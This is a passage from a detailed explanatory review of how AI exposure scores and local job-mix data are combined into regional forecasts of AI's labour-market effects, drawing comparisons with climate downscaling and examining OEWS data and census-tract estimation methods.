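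Training on simulated futures helps, but *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) points out that an emulator trained this way inherits the biases of the physical model that produced the simulations. If that model produces too little summer rain, so will the emulator. Climate scientists can at least train on physical simulations of a warmer world, whereas job forecasters have no equally well-founded simulation of an economy in which AI does much of the work.

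### Downscaling still usually helps

These failures don't justify going back to the raw output of global models. Averaged over the continental United States, both versions of quantile mapping that Lanzante and colleagues tested had considerably smaller errors than the raw output, in both the past and the future. They conclude that downscaling adds considerable value in most cases and that their findings do not make existing downscaled data useless.

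*Statistical downscaling skill under present climate conditions* (Maraun, Widmann and Gutiérrez, 2018) provides similar evidence from Europe, summarizing a comparison of many methods at 86 weather stations. Methods based on bias correction mostly performed well, but almost every method poorly represented how weather varies from place to place. The comparison used reanalysis data and covered only the present climate, so it is weaker evidence about projections.

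The same paper says that bias correction "cannot add value, but only climatological detail," meaning that the correction contains no information about the processes that produce local weather. A correction that removes a 3°C error still adds value in the sense of bringing the figure closer to the truth.

Even the modest claim that downscaling beats raw output has exceptions. Lanzante and colleagues mention another team's finding that two popular methods did worse than the raw output for late-century temperatures in the Sierra Nevada, probably because of snow. Their own test was also fairly lenient, because the coarse data differed from the fine data only in resolution. A real global model may also put storms in the wrong place.

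Downscaling seems to improve most local figures but make a few much worse. The bad cases tend to be in places with a sharp local feature, such as a coast or a snow line. A user who checks only average or past accuracy will miss these cases.

### The comparison with jobs

The main elements of climate downscaling have fairly close counterparts in local job forecasts.

| Climate | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Output of a global model | Driving forecast, such as a national estimate of jobs lost |
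| Map of mountains and coasts | Local job mix |
| Transfer function | One score per occupation, averaged over the local job mix |
| Thermometer and rain gauge records | Employment and payroll records |
| Stationarity in a warmer climate | The assumption that AI will affect jobs as earlier technologies did |
| Storm track in the wrong place | National job losses in the wrong occupations |
| One grid cell for 20 rain gauges | One score for an occupation at every employer |
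| Ocean temperatures that pass as rainfall | Local figures checked only against the national total |

Inherited error carries over most directly, since the local job figures come straight from the national ones. The stationarity problem carries over too, and is probably worse for jobs because many forecasters have never fitted their rule to local outcomes. Inflation is less of a concern, because averaging scores over a job mix doesn't exaggerate differences between places and is more likely to make them look too similar. Forecasters can avoid the empty validation test by comparing their figures with what actually happened to local jobs.

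Climate models rest on physical laws such as the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, but economics has no such laws for jobs. Air that leaves one grid cell has to enter another, whereas a job lost in San Jose does not have to reappear anywhere. Physical laws let a regional climate model calculate how a valley would respond to conditions nobody has observed. Job forecasters have to rely much more on what happened with earlier technologies.

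Unlike rain, people also react to forecasts, and their reactions can change the outcomes that researchers would use to test those forecasts. If a college closes its bookkeeping course because of a gloomy forecast, fewer people will train as bookkeepers, and those already in the job may find it easier to keep it. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. An employer who reads that AI will soon replace office clerks might stop hiring them before the technology is good enough to do the work.

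Job forecasters have a large advantage over climate scientists because they can check their forecasts much sooner. Benestad notes that it will take decades to find out whether today's climate projections were realistic. Digital Planet's estimate for San Jose covers the next two to five years, so employment records will soon show whether the jobs it considers at risk have disappeared. It will be harder to tell how many disappeared because of AI.

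## What the exposure scores measure

Most local AI job figures start from a list of exposure scores. The best-known list comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rated the tasks in O\*NET. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### From tasks to a score

For each task, the raters asked whether a large language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least half without making the result worse. They then gave the task one of four labels:

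| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | AI doesn't halve the time, or it lowers the quality |
| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time |
| E2 | A chatbot alone could not, but additional software built on it could |
| E3 | AI could halve the time if it could also work with images |

In their analysis, they treat E3 as part of E2.

An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. Human raters mostly rated a shorter list of general activities, usually without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions," for example, covers both casino cashiers and online merchants, though only the cashiers have to work in person. Human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label about 66% of the time. Eloundou and her coauthors acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

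The labels become numbers by a simple rule:

task score = 1 for E1, w for E2 or E3, and 0 for E0

The occupation's score is an average of its task scores:

occupation score = sum of (share of work time × task score)

Eloundou and colleagues had no data on how much time workers spend on each task, so they gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the others. This weighting is rough, and they note that barbers get a surprisingly high exposure score. Some later indices use time shares estimated from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

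The weight w is the credit a task gets if AI would need further software to speed it up. Eloundou and colleagues usually set it at 0.5, because building and installing such software takes extra investment, but they also report results for 0 and 1. The choice makes a large difference for this invented claims clerk at an insurance company:

| Task | Share of time | Label | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
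|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 25% | E1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Check claims against company records | 45% | E2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Assess photos of damage | 10% | E3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Meet customers in person | 20% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.525** | **0.80** |

All three scores rest on the same opinion of what AI can do. But researchers often count the workers in occupations that score above 0.5. By that count, a county with 1,000 of these clerks has no exposed clerks at w = 0 and 1,000 at w = 0.5. Small errors in the time shares can change the count just as much. If the clerks spent 26% of their time with customers and 39% on company records, their score at w = 0.5 would be 0.495, and none of the 1,000 would be counted.

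### How much credit to give to future software

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how much such choices matter. They had seven AI models from six developers label all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version of O\*NET. The models judged each task's exposure to a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets.

The three MIT researchers varied the context given to the models and the calibration of the results. In half of the runs, the models received up to five news or research passages about the task and six facts about the occupation, such as how often its workers talk face to face, and had to split the task into steps and base the label on whatever takes up most of the time. For calibration, the researchers either averaged the seven models equally or chose weights that brought the result closer to people's observed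 use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

With w at 0.5, the four combinations give these numbers of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5:

| | Equal average | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| **Without context** | 69.0 million (53%) | 49.9 million (38%) |
| **With context** | 39.0 million (30%) | 30.1 million (23%) |

The 2023 scores give 36.2 million, or 28%. So the same seven models can produce a number well above the older estimate or somewhat below it.

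Calibration lowers the count because it gives more weight to models with low scores. About 92% of the tasks show no Claude use in the data, so those models fit best. One model, Qwen3, gets half the total weight. The effect of context is harder to explain because the experiment added the passages, facts and instructions together.

Mouchel and colleagues then changed w. The table shows workers in occupations above 0.5, in millions:

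| w | 2023 scores | With context, equal average | With context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new indices show more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do if only direct exposure counts, but far fewer if future software counts in full. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41% of tasks into E2 or E3, the categories for what AI might do after somebody builds the right software. The newer models, given context, put only 12% to 24% there, which is why the count falls when future software is included. Six of the seven also used E1, the category for what AI can do by itself, more often than GPT-4 had.

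Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value of w, since it depends on what the index is for. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) still provide some evidence in *Nine Raters, One Index*, which compares exposure ratings with what British workers said about their own use of AI in 2023–24. For most of the models they tried, use was more closely related to direct exposure than to exposure that needs further software. Their main estimate implies a w of about 0.34, but it is too imprecise to rule out 0.5.

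That estimate describes what people were using at the time, but a forecast for 2035 has to allow for software that companies will build by then. A low w therefore makes sense for describing the present, and a higher w for a ten-year forecast. A forecaster who publishes a local count should at least report it for more than one value of w.

The new index also has weaknesses. Nobody with experience of the jobs checked the final labels, and the seven models used to judge what larger systems can do are fairly small. The news passages come mainly from English-language business and technology outlets, which cover AI in offices more than in physical work.

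### Scores based on observed use

Some exposure scores measure what people do with AI rather than what it could do. Anthropic matches Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks, and Microsoft researchers did something similar with about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant. Each set of scores covers the users of one product, who are not a cross-section of the workforce.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compare occupations' shares of AI use with their shares of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of use through its enterprise channel. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. The occupational mix of Copilot's users is closer to that of the whole workforce.

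The ranking also changes as the users change. Between Anthropic's first data release, from December 2024, and its fifth, from February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut think this mostly reflects changes in who was using Claude and for what, because Anthropic launched a popular programming tool between the two releases.

One correction reweights the scores to match employment, replacing each occupation's share of conversations with its share of jobs. Statistical assistants, who were near the top, fall 340 places, and the new top group consists of customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. But large occupations now rise partly because they are large, so multiplying these scores by local job counts would count an occupation's size twice.

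Matching conversations to tasks is difficult too. Yin and Ogut cite research in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents," a task found only in occupations that employ 1.6% of workers. Many other workers edit documents, but O\*NET doesn't list editing as one of their tasks.

A low score for observed use can also have several explanations. Lawyers, for example, may rarely use Claude because they have a specialized legal service, not because AI can't help them.

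Anthropic's main measure has a further problem, which is that it depends on the 2023 ratings. Its score for a task is:

task score = enough use × rated feasible in 2023 × automation factor

"Enough use" is 1 if the data contain at least 100 uses of Claude for the task, and "rated feasible" is 1 if the task scored at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. Otherwise, each is 0. The automation factor runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when Claude does the task itself rather than helping a person do it. If the 2023 raters thought AI could not help with a task, its score is zero no matter how many people now use Claude for it.

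This makes it partly circular to check the 2023 scores against Anthropic's measure. Mouchel and colleagues found that when a random task that Anthropic's measure counts as used is paired with a random one that it doesn't, the 2023 scores rank the used task higher about 77% of the time, with ties counted as half. Among tasks that had passed the 2023 filter, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The new indices scored 64% to 67% on the same tasks. So most of the apparent success of the 2023 scores comes from the filter.

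### Agreement in rank and in level

Henseke and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the choice of rater matters. They had nine AI models rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation group under the same instructions, then combined the ratings with a survey of British workers. The models ranked jobs by exposure in largely similar ways, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for any two models.

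The share of British jobs rated highly exposed, meaning a score above 0.5, ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending only on the model. Average scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46, so the cutoff exaggerates the differences between models, but many reports publish counts above a cutoff.

Changing the definition of exposure had a similar effect. Henseke and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI saves a quarter of the time. When they raised the threshold to half, as in the 2023 ratings, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs stayed nearly the same.

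Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the 2023 exercise with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. Scores varied much more for some occupations than for others. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Claude ranks accountants high and Google's Gemini ranks them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The choice of model also changed the sign of Yin, Vu and Persico's estimates of how AI affected employment in US counties.

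Measures built in different ways also tend to produce similar rankings. An older index by Felten and colleagues uses the abilities an occupation requires instead of its tasks. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job ads, the index has a correlation of 0.79 with ratings by fourteen language models. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, finds that exposure measures converge on high-wage jobs.

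This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yu (2026) points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* that the 2023 scores and Felten's index are not independent, because both use O\*NET. Language models have also been trained on much of the same commentary about which jobs AI will change. If that commentary is wrong, the models may all be wrong in the same way, and Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models cannot reveal such a shared error.

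Much of the agreement also reflects the obvious fact that chatbots are more useful at a desk than on a building site. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) proposes a measure based on whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Across 894 occupations, its correlation with the 2023 scores is about 0.91, but this falls to about 0.4 when physical tasks are left out. The scores therefore distinguish accountants from roofers much more reliably than from other office workers.

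*Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) reports that, when compared with actual AI use, exposure indices put occupations in a reasonable order but don't accurately show how much use differs between them. No index explains more than about 13% of the variation in use, so even the order must be fairly loose.

### The official US categories

When it made its 2026 categories, the Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided the disagreement about levels by converting five existing sets of scores into percentile ranks. Some of the sets were theoretical and others were based on observed use. The agency then took the median rank for each occupation and used a clustering method to sort the occupations into four groups. If an occupation has ranks of 45, 60, 70, 75 and 95, for example, its median is 70, regardless of how high the top rank is. Where a source had no score for an occupation, the agency estimated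 one.

This is a sensible way to use scores that agree more on how occupations rank than on how exposed they are. But the categories are relative, and the agency warns that being in the top one does not mean exposure is high in absolute terms. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, no occupation would change category. A state can use the categories to find what share of its jobs fall in the most exposed group, but not how much of that work AI could do. California is already working to combine measures like these with its own employment data, according to the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

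Taking the median also doesn't remove errors that the sources share. All five treat an occupation as a collection of tasks, abilities or activities, and ignore how these depend on one another. If a clerk can't approve a claim until an inspector has visited the house, faster paperwork may save very little time. Most also leave out AI that generates images or video.

For the official job projections, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff used Felten's index, and later the 2023 scores, to choose which occupations to examine for effects of generative AI. An occupation with a mistakenly low score might therefore get less attention.

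### Old scores and newer AI

The theoretical sources behind the 2026 categories, like much current research, assume AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the 2023 ratings as an empirical foundation of the debate about the future of work, although they measure what a language model could do in early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues think people still use the ratings partly because nobody designed the rating exercise to be repeated.

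It would be natural to assume that better AI simply raises every score. In the comparison by Mouchel and colleagues, many scores went down. Of the tasks that GPT-4 rated E2 in 2023, their calibrated index moved 18% up to E1, including preparing legal briefs and analyzing competitors' prices. It moved 41% down to E0, including inspecting construction sites and presenting cases to juries. The effect on some occupations was dramatic:

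| Occupation | 2023 score | Calibrated 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

AI did not get worse at court reporting between 2023 and 2026, so that drop must come from the method. The new index uses different models, instructions and descriptions of the AI system, so the changes in scores don't measure progress alone. The rise for paralegals is consistent with progress, because a system that can browse the web and work with documents no longer needs special software for much of their work.

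The scores cannot reflect some AI progress. A task gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as a chatbot can halve the time it takes. If AI later learns to do the whole task without help, the score stays at 1, though the change could matter greatly to someone who does the task for a living. As AI improves, more office tasks will reach the maximum, and the scores will become less useful for telling office jobs apart.

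New technology can also change which jobs rank as most exposed. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that earlier measures of computerization and automation ranked lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as more exposed, while recent ones rank analytical, administrative and managerial work that way. Much better robots might change the ranking again.

### Which errors reach the local figure

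If every exposure score is too high by the same factor, the ranking of places stays the same, as it does with forecasts of job losses, but errors in particular occupations can change it. Suppose a hospital town has an average exposure of 0.40 and a town with many insurance offices has 0.30. If only the scores for medical jobs are too high, the hospital town's true average might be 0.25, which would rank it below the insurance town.

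Medical and legal jobs are a realistic source of such errors. The calibrated 2026 index is well below the 2023 scores for healthcare practitioners and above them for legal occupations, so switching from the 2023 scores to the 2026 index would tend to lower the measured exposure of hospital towns and raise that of places with many law firms.

Counts of workers above a cutoff are less predictable, because even an error that inflates every score by the same percentage affects places differently. If every score is 10% too high, the claims clerks in the invented example, scored at 0.525, should be at about 0.48, which is below the cutoff. Correcting the scores would remove all 1,000 workers from the count of a county that employs 1,000 of these clerks, but none from that of a county with 1,000 workers in an occupation scored at 0.9.

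The argument for local figures rests first on the premise that the scores capture what AI does to work. That premise therefore holds much better for some uses than for others. Seattle would probably rank above Yakima on almost any of these measures, but the order of two metros with many office jobs could easily depend on which model produced the scores. Washington's count of exposed jobs might have been far higher or lower with another equally defensible set of scores.

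## Regional maps built from the local job mix

On a regional exposure map, an occupation has the same score everywhere, so any difference between two places comes from the local job counts. Maps therefore depend especially on the second premise of the argument for local figures, that the data show the local job mix well enough.

### How a place gets its score

The usual formula is a weighted average:

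exposure of a place = sum of (workers in each occupation × occupation's score) / total workers

Digital Planet gives a worked example of the calculation for Abilene, a metro area in Texas. Abilene has 50 chief executives, an occupation with a score of 0.63, so they add 50 × 0.63 = 31.5 to the metro area's total. Across all occupations, the total is 31,890.5. Dividing this by the 63,940 workers in occupations with a score gives Abilene an exposure of about 0.50.

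The figure of 31,890.5 is a sum of workers' exposure scores, not a count of exposed jobs. Two workers who each score 0.5 add as much to it as one who scores 1 and another who scores 0.

Forecasters also must decide how to treat occupations that have no score. Digital Planet removes them from the total. Washington State keeps them, and The Seattle Focal reports that 25% of the state's jobs are exposed, 64% have low or no exposure, and 11% are in unrated occupations. Removing the unrated jobs would have raised the exposed share to 25 / 89, or 28%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the missing scores, as it did for 75 of the 831 occupations in its exposure categories.

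Averaging makes places look much more alike than occupations do. Suppose there are only two occupations, office clerks with a score of 0.6 and builders with a score of 0.1:

| | Clerks | Builders | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Town B | 40% | 60% | 0.30 |

With two occupations, the gap between the towns' scores is the gap between the occupations' scores multiplied by the difference in job shares between the towns, so a gap of 0.5 between occupations becomes a gap of only 0.1 between towns (0.5 × 0.2). Real places have more occupations, but their job mixes overlap a lot because nearly every place needs shops, schools, clinics and offices.

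A few regional projections get their local differences from an assumption about how fast each area will adopt AI. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) score 236 occupations in five technology centers for their exposure to AI agents, which carry out whole workflows. They multiply each occupation's score by an adoption factor for the metro. With their settings, the factor for 2030 is about 0.91 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 0.81 in Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 0.69 in New York. An accountant in New York therefore gets a score 24% lower than one in San Francisco, and the gap is the same for every other occupation. The local job mix does not affect an occupation's score.

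### The main maps

Most well-known maps use a version of the weighted average. In 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* applied the 2023 task ratings to American metros and counties. For its 2026 map, Brookings switched to Anthropic's scores, which depend on observed use of Claude. OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) maps regions in many countries.

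*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) matches more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that each occupation requires. The MIT-based project is the most elaborate of these efforts and uses a supercomputer to represent 151 million American workers. Indeed Hiring Lab based its 2026 scores for 386 metros on job ads posted on Indeed.

| Map | What the scores measure | Unit | Range | Intended use |
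|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | Tasks AI could do in half the time | Share of workers with at least 20% of tasks exposed | 13% to 48% across regions | Fitting policy to each region |
| Brookings, 2025 | Tasks AI could do in half the time | Average score, given as a share of workers | 27% in Mono County to 43% in Santa Clara County, within California | Tracking exposure and planning retraining |
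| Chopra and colleagues, 2025 | Skills that existing AI tools can perform | Share of wages | National average 11.7%; Virginia 12.5% | Testing policies before spending on them |
| Brookings, 2026 | Tasks people already use Claude for | Average score, given as a share of workers | 10% to 17% across states | Seeing where AI may become a political issue |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026 | Skills generative AI could transform | Share of skills in a typical local job ad | About 40% to 60% across metros | Comparing potential change between metros |
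| Washington State, 2026 | Tasks on which AI could save significant time | Share of jobs with at least half of tasks exposed | 13% to 30% across regions | A first look, with wage records to follow |

Percentages from different maps are not comparable. The OECD counts a worker as exposed if AI could halve the time for a fifth of the job's tasks, while Washington requires significant time savings on half of them. The OECD expects that once companies have built more software around AI, over 70% of workers will be exposed by its lower standard, but only about 40% will have at least half of their tasks exposed.

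The 2025 Brookings figures are also easy to misread. The method note describes multiplying each occupation's average rating by local employment and summing, which gives an average score. But Brookings presents San Jose's 43% as the share of workers who could see AI affect half or more of their tasks. If every worker in a town scored 0.43, the average would be 43%, yet no worker would have half of their tasks exposed.

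Chopra and colleagues measure exposure in wages instead of jobs, which gives well-paid workers more weight. Suppose a town has five exposed workers who earn $100,000 each and five unexposed workers who earn $50,000 each. The exposed workers hold half of the town's jobs but earn two-thirds of its wages.

Indeed's scores describe the jobs employers are advertising. If software companies in a metro stopped hiring but kept their staff, the metro's score would fall, although its programmers would be as exposed as before. Occupations with high turnover probably get too much weight, because employers have to keep advertising them. Indeed also scores whole sectors, so its figures can't distinguish between two metros that advertise different jobs within software development.

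None of the organizations presents its map as a forecast of job losses. Chopra and colleagues compare theirs to a map of earthquake zones, which identifies places at risk without predicting when one will happen. The comparison is reasonable, except that earthquake maps draw on records of past earthquakes, and nobody has a long record of AI's effects on local jobs.

### How much places differ

Most American metros have fairly similar AI exposure scores. On Indeed's list, San Jose scores 59 and Seattle 57, but Huntsville, Alabama, in tenth place, scores about 49. The 376 metros below it all score between roughly 40 and 49. A one-point difference could separate two metros by dozens of ranks, so being ranked the 150th most exposed metro would mean very little.

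Brookings found a similar pattern in 2025, with exposure averaging 35% in the 821 most urban counties and 30% in 1,053 rural ones. By this measure, using a single national figure for every county would not be far off on average. The local figure matters most at the extremes, such as Santa Clara County.

County-level estimates matter more in some states than in others. California includes both Silicon Valley and remote mountain counties, so the state average describes many of its counties poorly. According to Brookings, exposure varies much less within North Dakota and Mississippi, where a state figure would serve most counties well. Differences can be greater abroad, and the OECD expects the most exposed region of Colombia to be three times as exposed as the least exposed one.

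Large gaps also make rankings more reliable. The main exposure estimates in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) differ widely between countries, for example 0.19 for Afghanistan and 0.33 for Germany. When the paper recalculated exposure with several alternative sets of scores, the ranking of countries hardly changed.

American states are harder to rank. In 2026, Brookings placed California, Massachusetts and New York among the most exposed states. Chopra and colleagues rank South Dakota, North Carolina, Utah and Delaware above California, partly because of those states' large administrative and financial sectors. Claude's users do a lot of programming, which probably raises California's score on the Brookings map.

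Chopra and colleagues also give two figures for Ohio, 11.8% in one passage and 11.34% in another. The discrepancy is less than half a point, but it determines whether Ohio ranks above or below Tennessee, at 11.6%.

They tested their approach against real AI use by sorting states into three tiers of Claude use and comparing these with tiers of predicted exposure. The tiers matched for 69% of states, while random sorting into three equal tiers would match about a third. But the test used their Surface Index, which covers only computing and technology jobs and accounts for 2.2% of wages. Their main claim is that 11.7% of wages is exposed, including administrative and financial work spread across the whole country. The test provides little evidence for that, and they acknowledge that adoption may follow a different pattern outside technology.

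They also argue that the index contains new information, because state GDP, income and unemployment each explain less than 5% of its variation across states. These are weak baselines. A state's GDP mostly reflects its population, so nobody would expect it to predict the share of wages that goes to bookkeepers. A fairer test would compare the index with the share of workers in office jobs, which anyone can look up.

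### Robots turn the map upside down

All of these maps are about software. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) made a similar map for robots. They identified 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, and used a language model to rate how closely each one relates to the physical and mental abilities that occupations require.

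The ranking of jobs by exposure to robots is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by exposure to AI. Across 22 broad occupation groups, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Construction work is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI, and computer work is near the opposite extreme.

The ranking of places therefore changes too. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries with high exposure to AI, while 62% are in industries with low exposure to robots. Wyoming and North Dakota have the largest shares of workers in industries highly exposed to robots, at 31% and 28%. Both states rank near the bottom in the 2026 Brookings map.

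Brookings and the OECD also describe generative AI as reversing the regional pattern of earlier automation, which mostly affected manufacturing regions and small towns. A planner in Wyoming who looked only at an AI map could underestimate the risk to the state if robots improved quickly. However, Sartor and colleagues leave out cost and current technical limits and regard their measure as an upper bound.

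The reversal also suggests that a large part of an AI map shows how many people work at desks, so the map is most informative about places where an ordinary guess would be wrong. Few people would think of Lexington Park, Maryland, as a technology center, for example, but it ranks sixth or seventh on Indeed's list because engineers test new military technology at its naval air station.

### How reliable the job counts are

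Most American maps get their job counts from OEWS, the government's survey of employment by occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the agency and its state partners contact up to 189,000 establishments (single workplaces, such as a store or a factory) twice a year. The agency then combines six of these rounds, covering three years and about 1.1 million establishments.

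The survey draws its sample from about 8.8 million establishments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. About 704,000 responded, which is 66% of those the survey could have reached but only 8% of all establishments. But the sampled establishments account for about 55% of national employment, because large employers are more likely to be in the sample.

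For every other establishment, the agency estimates the job mix from similar ones:

1. It takes the establishment's total employment from unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employers.
2. It finds ten establishments that responded, or as few as five if necessary, and that resemble the missing one in industry, location, size and ownership.
3. It combines their job mixes, giving more weight to the closest matches, and applies the result to the missing establishment.

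For example, if a 30-person accounting firm in Abilene doesn't respond, the agency might estimate its numbers of accountants, clerks and receptionists from ten other small accounting firms. Some of those firms can be in other areas, since the agency adjusts their wages for location. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it makes local employers look more typical than they are. If Abilene's accounting firms had already automated their clerical work, an estimate based on firms in other cities wouldn't reflect that change.

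Ordinary sampling error has little effect on a place's average exposure. If Abilene had 100 chief executives instead of 50, its exposure would rise by only 0.0001. To move the average by 0.01, the survey would have to put about 1,300 people, or 2% of the workforce, in occupations whose scores were all 0.5 too high or all 0.5 too low for them. So the data are probably good enough to give Abilene's exposure as about 0.50. They are less suitable for ranking Abilene against a metro at 0.51, or for estimating how many people in Abilene work in one small occupation.

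#### Missing jobs

Some errors don't average out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics checks every estimate before publication to make sure it doesn't reveal information about a particular employer. This check is most likely to affect an occupation in which one local company employs nearly everyone, and that occupation may be what makes the place unusual.

Suppose an area has 60,000 workers, including 3,000 claims clerks at one large insurance office. The clerks have an exposure score of 0.9 and everyone else averages 0.45, so the true average for the area is 0.47. If the agency withholds the number of clerks and a forecaster leaves them out of the calculation, the result is 0.45, and the map omits the area's most exposed group of workers.

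The survey also leaves out the self-employed, private household workers, the military and most of agriculture. Counts by Chopra and colleagues give a rough idea of the gap, with about 134 million workers in OEWS compared with 151 million in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey.

The missing farm jobs matter most in rural areas. Suppose a county has 10,000 farm workers with an exposure score of 0.05 and 40,000 other workers with an average of 0.45. An OEWS map that left out all the farm workers would show 0.45 instead of the true average of 0.37. Maps that use only this survey therefore probably make farming areas look more exposed than they are and understate the difference between the countryside and the city.

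#### Old data

The May 2025 estimates include responses from as far back as November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The agency updates each establishment's total employment, so it would soon notice if a call center closed. But if a company replaced 50 clerks with 50 technicians, its total would stay the same, and the change might not appear in the data until the company was next surveyed. A delay of up to three years hardly matters when the job mix changes slowly, but AI could change it faster than that.

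### Maps below the metro level

OEWS has no figures for single counties, so a county map needs a different source or an extra assumption. Brookings gives an exposure of 26.7% for Mono County, California, but doesn't explain in its method note how it obtained the county's job mix.

One solution is to score regions by their mix of industries. Sartor and colleagues first calculate an average score for each industry from its national job mix, then weight these scores by each industry's share of county employment. *Inteligencia artificial y empleo en España* (2025) does much the same for Spanish provinces. Official counts of jobs by industry are available for small areas, so the scores include real local information. But this method gives every employer in an industry the same job mix. A bank's headquarters in Madrid and a branch in a provincial town would have the same score per worker, although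 the headquarters has far more analysts and programmers.

In *Downscaling Occupational Employment Data from the State to the Census Tract Level*, Wang, Agrawal and colleagues estimated employment in 808 occupations for 72,538 census tracts, which are neighborhoods of a few thousand people. They took the idea of downscaling partly from climate science and offered two methods.

#### The Base Method

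The simpler one, which they call the Base Method, divides up each state's jobs according to where workers live:

tract's workers in an occupation = state's workers in that occupation × tract's share of all the state's workers

A tract with 0.1% of Washington's workers gets 0.1% of the state's software developers, 0.1% of its loggers and 0.1% of everyone else. Its estimated job mix must therefore be the same as the state's. This follows directly from the formula. For occupation *o*, let *Nₒ* be the number of workers in the state, *N* the state's total across all occupations and *x* the tract's share of the state's workers:

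occupation's share of the tract's jobs = (*Nₒ* × *x*) / (*N* × *x*) = *Nₒ* / *N*

The *x* cancels, so the size of the tract makes no difference. An exposure map built this way would give every tract in Washington the state's 25%, whether it was in downtown Seattle or the orchards around Yakima. The map would have 72,538 figures for the country but no more information about exposure than a list of the state figures.

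#### The Full Method

The Full Method adds demographic information. Wang and colleagues divide the population into 32 groups by age, sex and race. They use the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, to find how many of an occupation's workers belong to each group. They then distribute those workers across tracts according to where each group lives.

In a simplified case with only men and women, a state has 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women. If a tract is home to 0.2% of the state's women and 0.1% of its men, it gets 900 × 0.002 + 100 × 0.001 = 1.9 nurses. The Base Method would give it about 1.5 if it had 0.15% of the state's workers.

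The differences this produces between tracts all come from age, sex and race. Two neighborhoods with the same population in each group get the same job mix, even if one is next to a university and the other next to a steelworks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that education or income might work better for some occupations. An exposure map built with the Full Method would be a demographic map, in which every white woman between 25 and 54 in a state had the same expected exposure.

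No survey counts detailed occupations by tract, so the researchers could check the results only for 22 broad groups, such as management or construction. For each group, they compared the estimated distribution across tracts with the American Community Survey's. The Full Method was more accurate for 13 groups, mostly in manual and service work, and the Base Method for the other nine: management, business and finance, engineering, social services, education, arts and media, healthcare practitioners, sales, and office support.

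Those nine groups include much of the work that AI maps are meant to show. For them, adding demographic detail gave worse estimates than assuming that every tract has the state's job mix. Wang and colleagues say the Base Method does better for smaller groups, but this can't be the whole explanation, because office support and sales are among the largest in the country. The full version beat the Base Method for computer and legal jobs when it used national or regional samples instead of state ones.

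An exposure map might work better if it used the survey's own counts of the 22 groups and gave each group an average score. This would lose detail, since "transportation" includes both airline pilots and crane operators. But the counts would reflect where people in each group actually live, and the broad distinction between desk work and physical work accounts for much of the variation in exposure.

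### Boundaries and commuters

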